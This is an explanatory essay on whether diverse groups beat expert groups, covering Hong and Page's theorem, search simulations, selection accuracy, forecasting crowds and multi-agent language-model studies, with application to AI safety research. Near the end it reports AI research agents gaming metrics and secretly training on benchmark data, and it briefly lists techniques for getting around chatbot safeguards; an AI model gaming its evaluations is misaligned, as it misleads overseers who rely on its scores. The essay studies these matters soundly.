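Romaniega also proved a theorem with the opposite conclusion, "ability trumps diversity", by changing some of the assumptions. In this version, there are no clones, and members contribute in random order, each with some chance of going next. Members can also disagree. If one moves the group from one solution to another and the next moves it straight back, the search ends there.

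No member of the ability group ever makes a solution worse. From some solutions, all members go directly to the best one. From each of the others, exactly one member can make progress. That member will eventually get a turn, so the group reaches the best solution with probability one.

The diversity group has a much wider range of moves. From every solution except the top and one other, the group has, for each better solution, a member who can move directly to it. At the exception, a single member makes things worse. Another member may later reverse the mistake, and the group then deadlocks below the top. Because this can happen, the diversity group's average is below 1 and the ability group wins.

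The result's apparent meaning again depends heavily on the labels. The ability group succeeds because some member can always make progress, which is what Hong and Page called diversity. The diversity group fails because of one harmful move and a rule that ends the search after a single reversal. Its disadvantage may also be tiny. If it has 100 equally active members and the other 99 can all improve the exceptional solution, the harmful member will get the next turn there only once in a hundred times, and even then a deadlock requires an immediate matching reversal. Romaniega claims only that plausible-looking assumptions can produce either conclusion, not that the theorem describes society.

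It does show how much Hong and Page's result depends on solvers never making things worse. Mayo-Wilson notes that in their model, adding a member can never harm a group. Page's popular version of the theorem omits this condition. It requires instead that one could list each solver's local optima, which Page describes as all the solvers being smart. Romaniega points out that a solver who always went to the worst possible solution would meet this requirement, because that solution would be their only local optimum.

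### What survives, and what people have made of it

Hong and Page established that a group of weaker but different solvers can beat a group of the best individual solvers, but not how often this happens outside their simulation or by how much. Reijula and Kuorikoski conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, agrees that the theorem does not literally apply in realistic cases, but thinks a "baton-passing" mechanism survives, in which different people improve a solution in turn. Barrett argues that this can happen even in bargaining between people with different values, a case the theorem excludes because it assumes all solvers rank solutions identically.

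Some philosophers have used the result this cautiously. Grim and colleagues cite Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, who took it to support only the claim that a community can have different properties from its members. But others overstated the result early on, as did Hong and Page themselves, who wrote "can outperform" in their paper's title but simply "outperforms" in its abstract. A University of Michigan press item, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, announced that a diverse group was more likely to beat a team of the best and brightest. Page then advised employers choosing two hundred people from thousands of smart applicants to seek out difference rather than rank them all by a crude ability score. That may be good advice, but as Thompson objects, it does not follow from the theorem.

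Others went further. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, whom Romaniega quotes, wrote that under the right conditions a random group of people who think differently is better than "a bunch of Einsteins", and built a case for democracy on this. *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) reports that people have typically taken the model to favour democracy over government by experts. Grim and colleagues found that a writer on medicine relied on the model to argue for moving away from evidence-based medicine. They also found it in a US Supreme Court brief about diversity in the armed forces, and among the four works cited for the expected benefits of a diversity requirement at the University of California, Los Angeles. Arguments about recruiting underrepresented groups need a further premise linking demographic to cognitive diversity, which Hong and Page did not supply.

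In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that developers should build communities of varied AI agents instead of pursuing one superintelligent model. They write that Hong and Page "prove" that diverse groups facing a sufficiently difficult problem can be expected to outperform expert groups. But the theorem requires more than a difficult problem, and its group of best solvers consists of copies of one solver. In the 2019 paper co-written with Grim, Singer had called it a mistake to use the model as a general argument against expertise.

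The clone assumption suits software better than people, since a company can run fifty copies of its best model. But a language model's output is partly random, so even identical copies may get stuck in different places. Singer and Garzino Demo count this as one source of diversity. They also propose giving agents different instructions, training data and architectures, and expect differently built models to make less correlated errors. To find out how much a mixed team would gain, developers would have to test where each model gets stuck and whether the others can make progress from there.

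## When diverse groups beat expert groups in search models

An expert should do well on new problems of the same kind. The best solvers in Hong and Page's simulation, ranked on a single ring of random heights, mostly don't, though people who cite the simulation against expertise treat them as experts. When modellers changed the landscape so that skill carried over to new problems, the diverse group sometimes won and sometimes lost, depending on the shape of the landscape, the range of methods, the size of the group and how its members worked together.

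### Luck and expertise

Grim and colleagues found jumps of 4 and 12 in all nine of the best solvers on one random landscape, but in none of the best nine on the next two. Across 100 landscapes, each jump appeared in between 20 and 30 per cent of the best solvers. Every solver has three of the twelve possible jumps, so each jump would appear in about 25 per cent of the best solvers if no jump were better than any other.

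A more direct test is to score the same solvers twice. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of the same paper, Grim, Singer and colleagues scored all 1,320 solvers on pairs of random landscapes and found an average correlation of 0.16. A solver's score on one landscape explains about 2.5 per cent of the variation in scores on the other (0.16² ≈ 0.025). The figure was about 1 per cent when Holman and colleagues compared the two halves of a single ring.

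Holman and colleagues compare these solvers to wine judges at the California State Fair. Robert Hodgson slipped the same wine into the tastings several times, and only about a tenth of the judges in a given year consistently put it in the same medal category. Those judges' consistency did not carry over to the following year, so they had probably been lucky. Similarly, an employer who tests 1,000 applicants on one such problem finds out which applicants happened to suit that problem. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates a related mistake, in which scientists ask an AI tool for advice and it gives them the methods of whoever is currently doing best, although those methods may not suit their problems.

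Holman and colleagues therefore suggest that the original result shows only that a diverse group typically does best on problems with no real experts.

### Landscapes with slopes

Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscape to make expertise possible. For a smoothing factor of x, they gave the first point a random height, then moved forward a random number of points between 1 and 2x. They gave the point they landed on a random height and joined the two with a straight line, then repeated the process around the ring. With a factor of 5, the points with random heights are about five apart on average, and the points between them form slopes.

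The table combines results from the two versions of the paper. "Best nine" means the nine highest-scoring individuals.

| Smoothing factor | Correlation of scores on two landscapes | Best nine with a jump of 1 | Best nine with a jump of 12 | Better group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 22% | 27% | Random |
| 1 | 0.89 | 99.9% | 33% | Random |
| 2 | 0.96 | 100% | 62% | Random |
| 3 | 0.98 | 100% | 85% | Random |
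| 4 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 96% | About equal |
| 6 | 0.98 | 99.3% | 99.9% | Best nine |

On smoother landscapes, the same few jumps do well almost everywhere. A jump of 1 can climb any slope to its peak, and a jump of 12, the longest available, has the best chance of crossing a valley. A jump of 2 adds little to a solver that already has a jump of 1, and it can overshoot a peak. At a factor of 1, almost none of the best solvers include it.

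The best nine overtake the random nine at a smoothing factor of about 4. At a factor of 6, they average 0.760 and the random group 0.756, a lead of 0.4 points on a scale of 100, compared with the random group's 2.3-point lead on the original landscapes. Grim and colleagues nevertheless found the best group's lead to be robust above the crossover. Both groups score much lower on smoothed landscapes than on random ones, because smoothing widens the valleys while the longest jump stays at 12.

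Grim and colleagues suggest that diverse groups win only where it is unclear whether the best solvers count as experts. Their correlations do not quite support this, because skill already carries over well at factors of 1 to 3, and the random groups still win there. Diversity can therefore beat real expertise in the model, as Holman and colleagues acknowledge.

### More methods and larger groups

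The crossover point depends on how many jumps solvers can choose from. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best nine solvers win if jumps can be up to 12 points long, but nine random solvers win if jumps can be up to 24. Grim and colleagues offer a very rough "rule of three", by which random groups do better once the longest jump is about three times the smoothing factor. They explain that the best solvers share a few good jumps, which make up a smaller part of a larger pool, while random solvers repeat one another less and so cover more of it.

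The number three may also have a geometric explanation. In a long series of random heights, one in three is higher than both its neighbours, so peaks are on average about three times the smoothing factor apart. The random group starts to win roughly when the longest jump can reach from one peak to the next. Enlarging the pool thus increases both the number of methods and the reach of the most powerful ones. The same effect might not occur in a research field that gained many new methods no more powerful than its old ones.

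Group size matters for a similar reason. Three random solvers together hold about seven of the twelve jumps on average, while nine hold about eleven. Grim and colleagues tested groups of three, six and nine, and found that experts did better relative to random solvers in smaller groups. In groups of three, experts won under the great majority of settings. Results for large groups are therefore a poor guide to hiring for a team of three.

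How members work together also matters. Grim and colleagues call taking turns a "relay" and searching simultaneously a "tournament", in which everyone restarts from the best point anyone found. The choice mattered a great deal on smoother landscapes, contrary to Hong and Page's impression. When jumps could be longer than about 10, tournaments strongly favoured random groups. Solvers with different jumps give the group more points to choose from than experts with the same jumps, who add little to each other's search when they start from the same point.

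### Mixed groups

An organisation can mix experts with random people. Grim and colleagues tested every such mixture in groups of nine, with jumps of up to 12. In tournaments, mixed groups beat all-expert and all-random groups at every smoothing factor, and the best had three or four experts. In relays on smoother landscapes, the best groups had seven or eight experts and one or two random members.

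These comparisons show how the groups ranked but not how far apart they were, because the researchers rescaled the scores so that the best group at each smoothing factor got 1 and the worst got 0. Some of the differences may be as small as the 0.4 points between the pure groups.

The mixed groups also show that performance depends on more than how many distinct jumps a group has. The researchers' maximally diverse group, built to repeat as few jumps as possible, always has all twelve, and it does best on the most random landscapes. In relays with a smoothing factor above 8, however, it loses to a group of eight random solvers and one expert, which can't have more distinct jumps. It must therefore matter which jumps belong to the same solver. A likely reason is that a solver with jumps of both 1 and 12 can cross a valley and climb the far side before handing over. Similarly, a biologist and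 a programmer may not be able to replace one person who knows both subjects.

### Stairways

Reijula and Kuorikoski used a different argument to reach a similar criticism of the original simulation. They found that only 13 per cent of random groups of ten lacked more than two of the twelve jumps, so most such groups try nearly everything within their reach. The best solvers have no real skill, because a random landscape has no pattern for a heuristic to exploit.

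In *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021) therefore gave the random ring a pattern by adding a "stairway", a series of points that rise steadily and lie certain distances apart. If the distances are 5 and 12, a solver with both of those jumps can climb the stairway. They made the problem more complex by increasing the number of different jumps the stairway required.

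With three required jumps, groups of the best solvers generally won, although random groups caught up once they had more than about ten members. Overall, Reijula and Kuorikoski found that ability was more valuable in small groups on stairways that needed few jumps, while random groups had a slight advantage when the groups were large and the stairways needed many jumps. Because Reijula and Kuorikoski built in the pattern that the experts used, the model shows that ability and diversity can trade off, but not how often real problems contain a stairway.

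They also tested a model from an earlier paper by Hong and Page, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions and a heuristic reverses some of them. With random starting points, neither kind of group did systematically better. This is weak evidence against diversity, because solvers in this model can hardly explore. Reversing the same decisions twice restores the original string, so a solver with four heuristics can reach only 2⁴ = 16 strings, however long the strings are. In the same model, a new member added more than the previous one in 23 per cent of cases for groups of three and 12 per cent for groups of eight. Diversity can therefore bring increasing returns, but on average each new member adds less than the one before.

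### Specialists, generalists and missing skills

In all of these models, any solver can take over from any other. *Role of Diversity in Team Performance* (Kiss, 2026) drops that assumption. Ten simulated managers work on tasks that require nine skills. Each manager has the same total skill, but a specialist has it all in one area and a generalist spreads it evenly. Managers can pass tasks only to others whose skills are similar enough to their own.

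When specialists could not pass work to anyone outside their own area, adding specialists from other areas did not help. Once specialists could pass work to generalists, mixed teams completed every task under most settings. All-specialist teams still did badly, and a wider range of specialists helped them only when Kiss let everyone pass work to everyone else.

Kiss also compared teams that scored the same on two standard measures of diversity, the average breadth of members' skills and the variety of their strongest skills. Some covered all nine skills well, while others were very weak in about half of them. The teams with gaps did worse when members' strongest skills were mostly the same, but better when those skills varied, because their members were more alike overall and could pass work on more easily. Kiss proposes also measuring how evenly the whole team's skill covers the areas it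 needs. This is close to coverage, but the results for teams with gaps show that coverage is of little use if people can't take over one another's work.

*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) uses "specialist" and "generalist" in a different sense. Its specialists consider few other agents' decisions, while its generalists consider many. Across 30 mathematical tasks, generalists did better when the difficulty lay in generating solutions, choosing between them or coordinating decisions. Specialists linked by a few generalists did better when agents had to balance competing objectives.

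The ranking also depended on how far agents could search in one step. When they could change each decision by up to 10 per cent of its range, eight agents who ignored one another scored 6.7 per cent higher than eight who considered everyone. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, the agents who considered everyone scored 7.3 per cent higher. Considering another colleague helps an agent judge which changes are improvements, but also makes a wide search much more complicated. All the agents in a group search by the same method, so the study concerns how much people need to understand about one another's work, rather than whether they should think differently.

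### Which conditions AI safety problems resemble

Grim and colleagues contrast problems that people can solve by steady improvement with "strategy resistant" ones, where a nearby solution is no more likely to be better than a distant one. AI safety seems to include problems of the first kind. Suppose a company has 5,000 test prompts that ask for help making weapons, and its chatbot complies with 3 per cent of them. Engineers can adjust the training, measure again and keep whatever helps. Everyone agrees that 2 per cent is better than 3, and someone who lowered the rate for last year's chatbot can probably do it again. If a few standard techniques produce most of the gains, the search models support choosing a team with good track records, perhaps with one or two members who work differently.

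Finding new ways around the same chatbot's safeguards may instead favour a large and varied group. People can try rare languages, role-play, computer code or very long conversations, and being good at one may not help with the others. Many people can also search at once and share whatever works, as in a tournament. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) offers some evidence from outside the search models, in groups of language models working on questions with correct answers. When no member started with the right answer, groups with more varied first answers improved more, and human groups showed the same pattern.

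The problem of aligning systems that are more capable than their overseers is harder to fit into these models. Some researchers see it mainly as a problem of checking work that people can't evaluate, and others as one of detecting hidden goals. In the models, everyone agrees how high each point is, even on the most rugged landscape. If researchers disagree about what would count as a solution, that condition isn't met, and the models don't show whether a diverse group or an expert group would do better.

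This argument for diversity concerns how people define the problem. According to a NOMIS Foundation page about *The Diversity Gap*, a psychology paper, science needs diversity in raising problems and setting the agenda, not just in solving problems. Holman and colleagues, following Page, say that the ruggedness of a landscape reflects how well people understand the problem. Someone who understood it perfectly could line up the solutions from worst to best. A newcomer who represented the problem better could therefore make it easier for everyone, but the simulations can't show this because all their solvers use the same ring.

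Researchers could find out which case they are in by asking:

- Do people rank the same proposals in the same order when they judge them independently? If not, they need to settle what they are trying to achieve before they can compare anyone's ability.
- Do the people who did best on one problem also do best on the next? A correlation near 0.16 would suggest luck, and one near 0.9 would suggest expertise.
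- Do small changes to a method usually lead to small changes in the result? If so, steady improvement is possible.
- Do most successes come from a few techniques or from many? Even where skill carries over, a wide range of useful techniques favours a diverse group.
- When the strongest team gets stuck, can people with other methods improve on its best solution? If they rarely can, their differences are not helping with this problem.

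A company that tracks failure rates over several generations of models may already have most of the data it needs. For systems more capable than their overseers, researchers would have to rely partly on stand-in tasks, such as asking people to supervise a model on a subject they know little about. They would also have to check whether skill at the stand-in task carries over to the real problem.

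## Why diverse ideas need good selection

The solvers in the search models can all tell immediately whether a new solution is better than the old one, but researchers usually can't. If someone proposes an unfamiliar way of detecting deception in AI systems, colleagues have to decide whether to spend a year on it before anyone knows if it works. If they are bad at telling good proposals from poor ones, having a wider range of proposals may lead them to pursue a worse one.

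### Choosing one proposal out of ten

Suppose two groups each write ten proposals, and a funder picks one from each group. The first group's members are strong and similar, so their proposals have an average quality of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The second group is weaker on average but more varied, with an average quality of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Selection accuracy here means the correlation between the funder's scores and the proposals' true quality, which is 0 for a funder who guesses and 1 for one who ranks every proposal correctly.

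If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten proposals is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The funder gets a share of that advantage equal to the selection accuracy:

expected quality of the pick = mean + selection accuracy × spread × 1.54

| Selection accuracy | Similar group | Varied group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 0.96 |
| 0.65 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 2.04 |

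A funder who can only guess which proposals are good should prefer the similar group, because its average proposal is better. A funder with perfect judgment can ignore the varied group's bad proposals and take its best one. The two groups do equally well when the funder's accuracy is about 0.65.

That crossover depends on the number of proposals. With three per group, the similar group wins even under perfect selection (1.42 against 1.35), but with a hundred per group, the varied group wins once accuracy passes 0.40. The example also assumes that the funder judges both groups equally well. Large differences in quality are easier to see than small ones, so a funder whose errors are the same size for both groups will rank the varied proposals more accurately. In that case, the varied group wins once accuracy on the varied proposals passes about 0.45. The threshold rises again if the funder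 makes larger errors about proposals from an unfamiliar discipline.

Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, distinguish two effects of variety. In Hong and Page's model, variety among the people searching can substitute for individual ability, whereas variety among the options makes the ability to evaluate them more valuable. Improving every proposal by the same amount makes the chosen one better but doesn't increase the gain from choosing carefully. They also simulated firms that could adopt one another's practices, and found that firms did worse when all of them had to adopt the most popular practice instead of checking which one suited them.

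### Teams of language models

Researchers can't easily vary people's ability without also varying how they think. They can come closer to separating the two with language models, by choosing how strong each model is and whether a team consists of copies of one model or models from different companies.

*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) tested teams of three models on 42 tasks, from debugging code to writing policy on organ allocation. It compared each team's final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means the team did no better than Opus alone. The judges who picked each team's final answer also graded it, so the study repeated the grading with independent judges.

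| Team | How it settled on an answer | Win rate | Win rate with independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different strong models | Judges picked one | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Claude Opus | Judges picked one | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Three different strong models | Members voted | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Three different strong models | Another model merged all three | 0.179 | 0.312 |

Maryanskyy and colleagues call this a "selection bottleneck". In their model, selector quality is the share of the distance from the team's average answer to its best answer that the selector manages to cover, which is the same quantity as selection accuracy in the worked example. A varied team wins when selector quality exceeds

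(best single model's average − team's average) / (team's expected best − team's average).

They estimated this threshold at about 0.57 from a pilot on eight tasks. The formula assumes that copies of one model produce equally good outputs, and the independent judges did call every comparison involving the copies a tie.

The numbers are less secure than the explanation. With independent judges, the varied team's win rate was only 11 points above an even split, down from 31 with the original judges. The original judges barely agreed about that team's answers. DeepSeek, the only judge whose maker had no model on any team, gave the varied team a slightly lower win rate than the copies (0.595 against 0.619). The comparison was also always with Claude Opus, so some wins may only mean that another model was better at that task. In an unplanned comparison, the win rate rose to 0.929 when a much weaker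 model replaced one strong model. That fits the idea that a good selector can ignore weak answers, but the swap also changed which companies' models were on the team.

*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) removed the problem of judgement by using 11 optimisation tasks that a program could score. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini were each best at some of them. Every team of identical models scored zero on at least one task, while the mixed team never did. But the mixed team lost much of this advantage when its members read one another's full solutions. On a scale from 0 to 1, debate raised scores by 0.012 over independent attempts for teams of identical models but lowered them by 0.078 for mixed teams. The average distance between members' solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 after they read each other's work.

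Criticism helped when faults were easy to find. In a packing problem, where a critic can see that the bag is too heavy and remove something, mixed teams found a valid solution in all ten debates and teams of identical models in only two. When the fault was a forbidden pattern hidden among many combinations of numbers, mixed teams never succeeded, while teams of identical models succeeded six times out of ten. In a separate test on three tasks, Ann and colleagues estimated the overall benefit of mixing models at 0.188, but it fell to 0.014 when one task was excluded. None of their multi-agent arrangements beat the best single-agent method on average.

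Merging did no harm here, although it was disastrous in the experiment by Maryanskyy and colleagues. A likely reason is that the merging model could see each proposal's score and, on most tasks, usually copied the best one, which amounts to selection.

A group can also have the right answer and vote for a wrong one. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a small model debate hard questions for three rounds and then vote. On science and logic questions, at least one copy of Llama-3.1-8B ended with the right answer 69.3 per cent of the time, but the vote produced it only 45.0 per cent of the time. The gap overstates what the teams knew, because the questions had four options and ten guesses will often include the right one. Still, copies that revised their answers alone did at least as well as those that debated, using less than half the computation. Each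 team consisted of copies of one model, but mixing models may not help much either. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that most mixed debate teams scored between the worst and the best single-model team.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three different models that debated for three rounds did no better than a vote among nine independent answers from the same models. Teams of strong models got 93.7 per cent right, teams of weak ones got 75.6 per cent, and mixed teams fell in between, ranked by their members' strength. But pooling votes from several different small models did substantially better than the best of them alone, so variety still helped when the models answered separately.

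Not all of this applies to people. Three copies of a model give nearly the same answer to a question, so they are a much weaker comparison group than three people with similar training. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the conformity they found partly to training that rewards models for agreeing with users, and people conform for other reasons. Colleagues who disagree can also spend a month on an experiment to find out who is right, while the models in these studies could only reread and reply. But the arithmetic of selection does apply to people, so the argument for diversity needs an estimate of how accurately people choose between ideas.

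### How well researchers judge safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree about which of two research proposals is better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

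Before the discussions, researchers agreed on 53 per cent of comparisons, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed with members of the other pair on 49 per cent. Agreement rose only for judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident, from 59 to 68 per cent, and these made up fewer than one in five judgements.

If scores follow a bell curve, agreement on 53 per cent of pairs corresponds roughly to a correlation of 0.09 between two researchers' scores. Each researcher's scores would then correlate at about 0.3 with whatever quality they both respond to (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). In the worked example, the similar group beats the varied one at that accuracy. The estimate is very uncertain, and the data are also compatible with no agreement at all.

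Researchers might do better in practice. They had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and one model wrote all the proposals, so the differences in quality may have been small. Baig and colleagues attribute 17 per cent of disagreements to one person misreading the text, which more time could fix. Other disagreements are harder to resolve. In 23 per cent of cases, researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

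To test AI models, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. The other models did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

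The team chose clear pairs for the test, so the 77 per cent figure overstates how well researchers would sort an ordinary pile of applications. It also measures agreement, not whether the preferred research would have worked. All ten researchers came from two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre. If people there share a blind spot about some unfamiliar method, they will agree in rejecting it and be scored as accurate.

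### When ideas are cheap

Selection is much easier when a test measures success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures that existing benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them on a small model and trying again after seeing the scores. Their best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models.

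For comparison, 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people closed 20 per cent. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But being able to try 150 ideas is the agents' main advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

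The study found little benefit from variety. The agents' scores improved while the range of methods they tried stayed roughly flat. This is weak evidence, because an effect of variety would be hard to see when variety barely changed. In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, and this did not improve the results. The agents were free to abandon those ideas, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit from people who keep working in different ways. It does suggest that a wider choice of starting points may add little where a reliable score exists.

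An earlier project supports the same conclusion about cost. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that agents spent 800 hours and about $18,000 closing 97 per cent of the gap to a model trained on correct answers.

As ideas become easier to produce, the ability to judge them becomes the limiting factor. In the worked example, a funder with an accuracy of 0.3 gains 0.23 over the similar group's average by choosing among ten proposals. Ten times as many proposals would raise the gain to 0.38, while doubling the accuracy would raise it to 0.46 without any new proposals. A funder with an accuracy of zero would gain nothing, however many proposals it had to choose from.

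Even a measurable goal needs some human judgement, because agents can raise a score without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4 per cent of their monitored runs for cheating, such as secretly training on benchmark data. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes a run in which a researcher who knew the task well failed to notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric. The danger is greater on tasks where people are poor judges of the work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that on such tasks, automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if the agents were not trying to sabotage the research.

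For hard-to-measure problems, an organisation that hires unusual thinkers to produce more proposals may gain little unless it also improves how it chooses among them. It could build better tests, give reviewers more time, or ask the unusual thinkers to help judge. If eight judges each had an accuracy of 0.3 and made independent errors, their average score would have an accuracy of about 0.66, just enough for the varied group to win. Averaging would help less if the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

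## Diverse forecasts and shared errors

The eight judges in the last example reached an accuracy of 0.66 by averaging, although none of them exceeded 0.3 alone. Averaging uses diversity differently from searching. A search group can ignore failed attempts as long as one member can improve the current solution and the group has some way to recognise the improvement. A group that averages doesn't have to recognise the best estimate, but every estimate affects the result, including the bad ones. It gains when members err in opposite directions, because their errors cancel.

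### The diversity prediction theorem

Hong and Page present another theorem that describes this cancelling exactly. If the crowd's prediction is the mean of its members' predictions, then

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the predictions.

In the theorem, diversity is the variance of the predictions, which is their average squared distance from their mean. Suppose the true value is 20 and three people forecast 10, 16 and 22. Their squared errors are 100, 16 and 4, which average 40. The mean forecast is 16, and the squared distances from it are 36, 0 and 36, which average 24. The crowd's squared error is (16 − 20)² = 16, which is 40 − 24.

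This always works because each person's error is the sum of their distance from the crowd's mean and the crowd's distance from the truth. When that sum is squared, the cross term averages to zero because distances from a mean add up to zero. Romaniega points out that this is Pythagoras's theorem in another form. It holds for any list of numbers, so it requires no assumptions about the people. Since a variance can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. The crowd can still do worse than its best member, as it does here, where the person who forecast 22 has a squared error of only 4.

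The equation seems to suggest that a crowd can reduce its error by adding diversity. The table shows what happens when a fourth person joins the three.

| Fourth forecast | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 20 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 32 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| 70 | 655 | about 565 | about 90 |

A forecast of 70 raises diversity from 24 to about 565, but it raises the average individual error by even more, so the crowd's error goes from 16 to about 90. Romaniega objects that diversity and accuracy can't be treated as independent, because both come from the same predictions. Changing one will generally change the other, so more diversity may make the crowd's forecast better or worse. Page overlooked this in a lecture, saying that a crowd needs low diversity to be badly wrong, but the crowd in the last row is badly wrong and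 very diverse. Elsewhere, Page warns that picking the three most diverse forecasters makes even less sense than picking the three most accurate.

Romaniega also notes that the crowd's error can't exceed the average individual error. Making everyone accurate enough is therefore guaranteed to reduce the crowd's error, but increasing diversity is not, however large the increase.

The forecast of 32 is further from the truth than any of the first three, yet it improves the crowd's average more than a perfect forecast of 20 does. The first three were too low on average, and only a forecast above 20 can fully correct that. But a group whose forecasts are all too low usually doesn't know it.

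### Correlated errors and effective group size

Over many questions, the value of a larger crowd depends on how often its members err in the same direction. Suppose n people are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

people with independent errors. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, take this formula for effective group size from the statistics of survey sampling, where interviewing ten members of one family yields less information than interviewing ten strangers.

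A hundred people whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as about two independent people. At 0.1, they count as about nine. A group's effective size never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between its members' errors, so expanding the first group from a hundred people to a thousand adds almost nothing to its effective size. Three equally accurate people whose errors correlate at 0.1 count as 2.5 and would outperform that group. If the eight judges' errors correlate at 0.3, they count as fewer than three, and the accuracy of their average score falls from 0.66 to about 0.45.

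Majority voting also relies on independent errors. By the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters on a yes-or-no question err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Romaniega, though scathing about Hong and Page's theorem, considers the jury theorem a real insight because its conclusion is not obvious from its assumptions.

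Suppose 30 of the 101 voters copy their answer from the same newsletter, which is also right 60 per cent of the time. Each voter is as reliable as before, but the majority is now right only about 61 per cent of the time. When the newsletter is wrong, the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 71 voters are, and on average only about 43 are. Adding voters wouldn't help if the same share of them copied the newsletter.

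### People and AI models predicting the same findings

In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) compared a crowd of researchers with a crowd of AI models. They asked 13 senior social scientists, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models which features of an academic paper, such as its field or its authors' estimated gender and race, would predict that it discussed racial or gender inequality. Some questions were about single features and others about pairs of features acting together. They scored the answers against a machine-learning analysis of a large set of papers, where 1 meant perfect agreement and 0 was the score expected from guessing.

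| Task | Average person | Average AI model | All people combined | All AI models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |

On the fourth task, pairs of features for gender, both people and models did little better than guessing on average.

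Combining predictions added between 0.15 and 0.22 to the people's scores and between 0.06 and 0.13 to the models'. The people's predictions were on average 86 per cent more diverse, and crowds with more diverse predictions gained more from aggregation. The people still led on single features when Li and colleagues compared crowds of equal size, so their lead did not come from having 73 people against 25 models. However, only the lead on race was statistically significant. On pairs of features for race, the models stayed ahead despite gaining less from aggregation, because the average model was much better than the average person. That lead could be due to chance.

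Both crowds also made mistakes that averaging could not remove. The share of female authors was among the strongest predictors of whether a paper discussed race, but only 18 of the 98 contributors picked it. Only six picked the share of Asian authors as a predictor of whether a paper discussed gender, although it was also among the strongest. People and models both seem to have assumed that authors' race predicts whether they write about race and that their gender predicts whether they write about gender.

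Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how quickly AI teams reach a ceiling on the variety of their answers. They ran teams of up to 30 agents on three sets of difficult questions and calculated how many independent agents would have produced equally varied answers. Thirty debating copies of a small Qwen model produced as much variety as about 1.2 independent agents on two multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on mathematics problems. When each copy reconsidered only its own answer to the mathematics problems, the team matched about six independent agents. Mixing three companies' models raised the ceiling for debating teams to between 1.8 and 2.9 independent agents. A larger Qwen model had a lower ceiling than the small one on all three tests.

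These figures partly measure agreement rather than error. Agents that all answer correctly give the same answer, so a team of perfect agents would have an effective size of one. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also checked whether agents were right and wrong on the same questions. By that measure, every team reached a ceiling on the mathematics problems, including those that had kept producing varied answers. The extra variety was largely different wrong numbers.

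### A few good forecasters or the whole crowd

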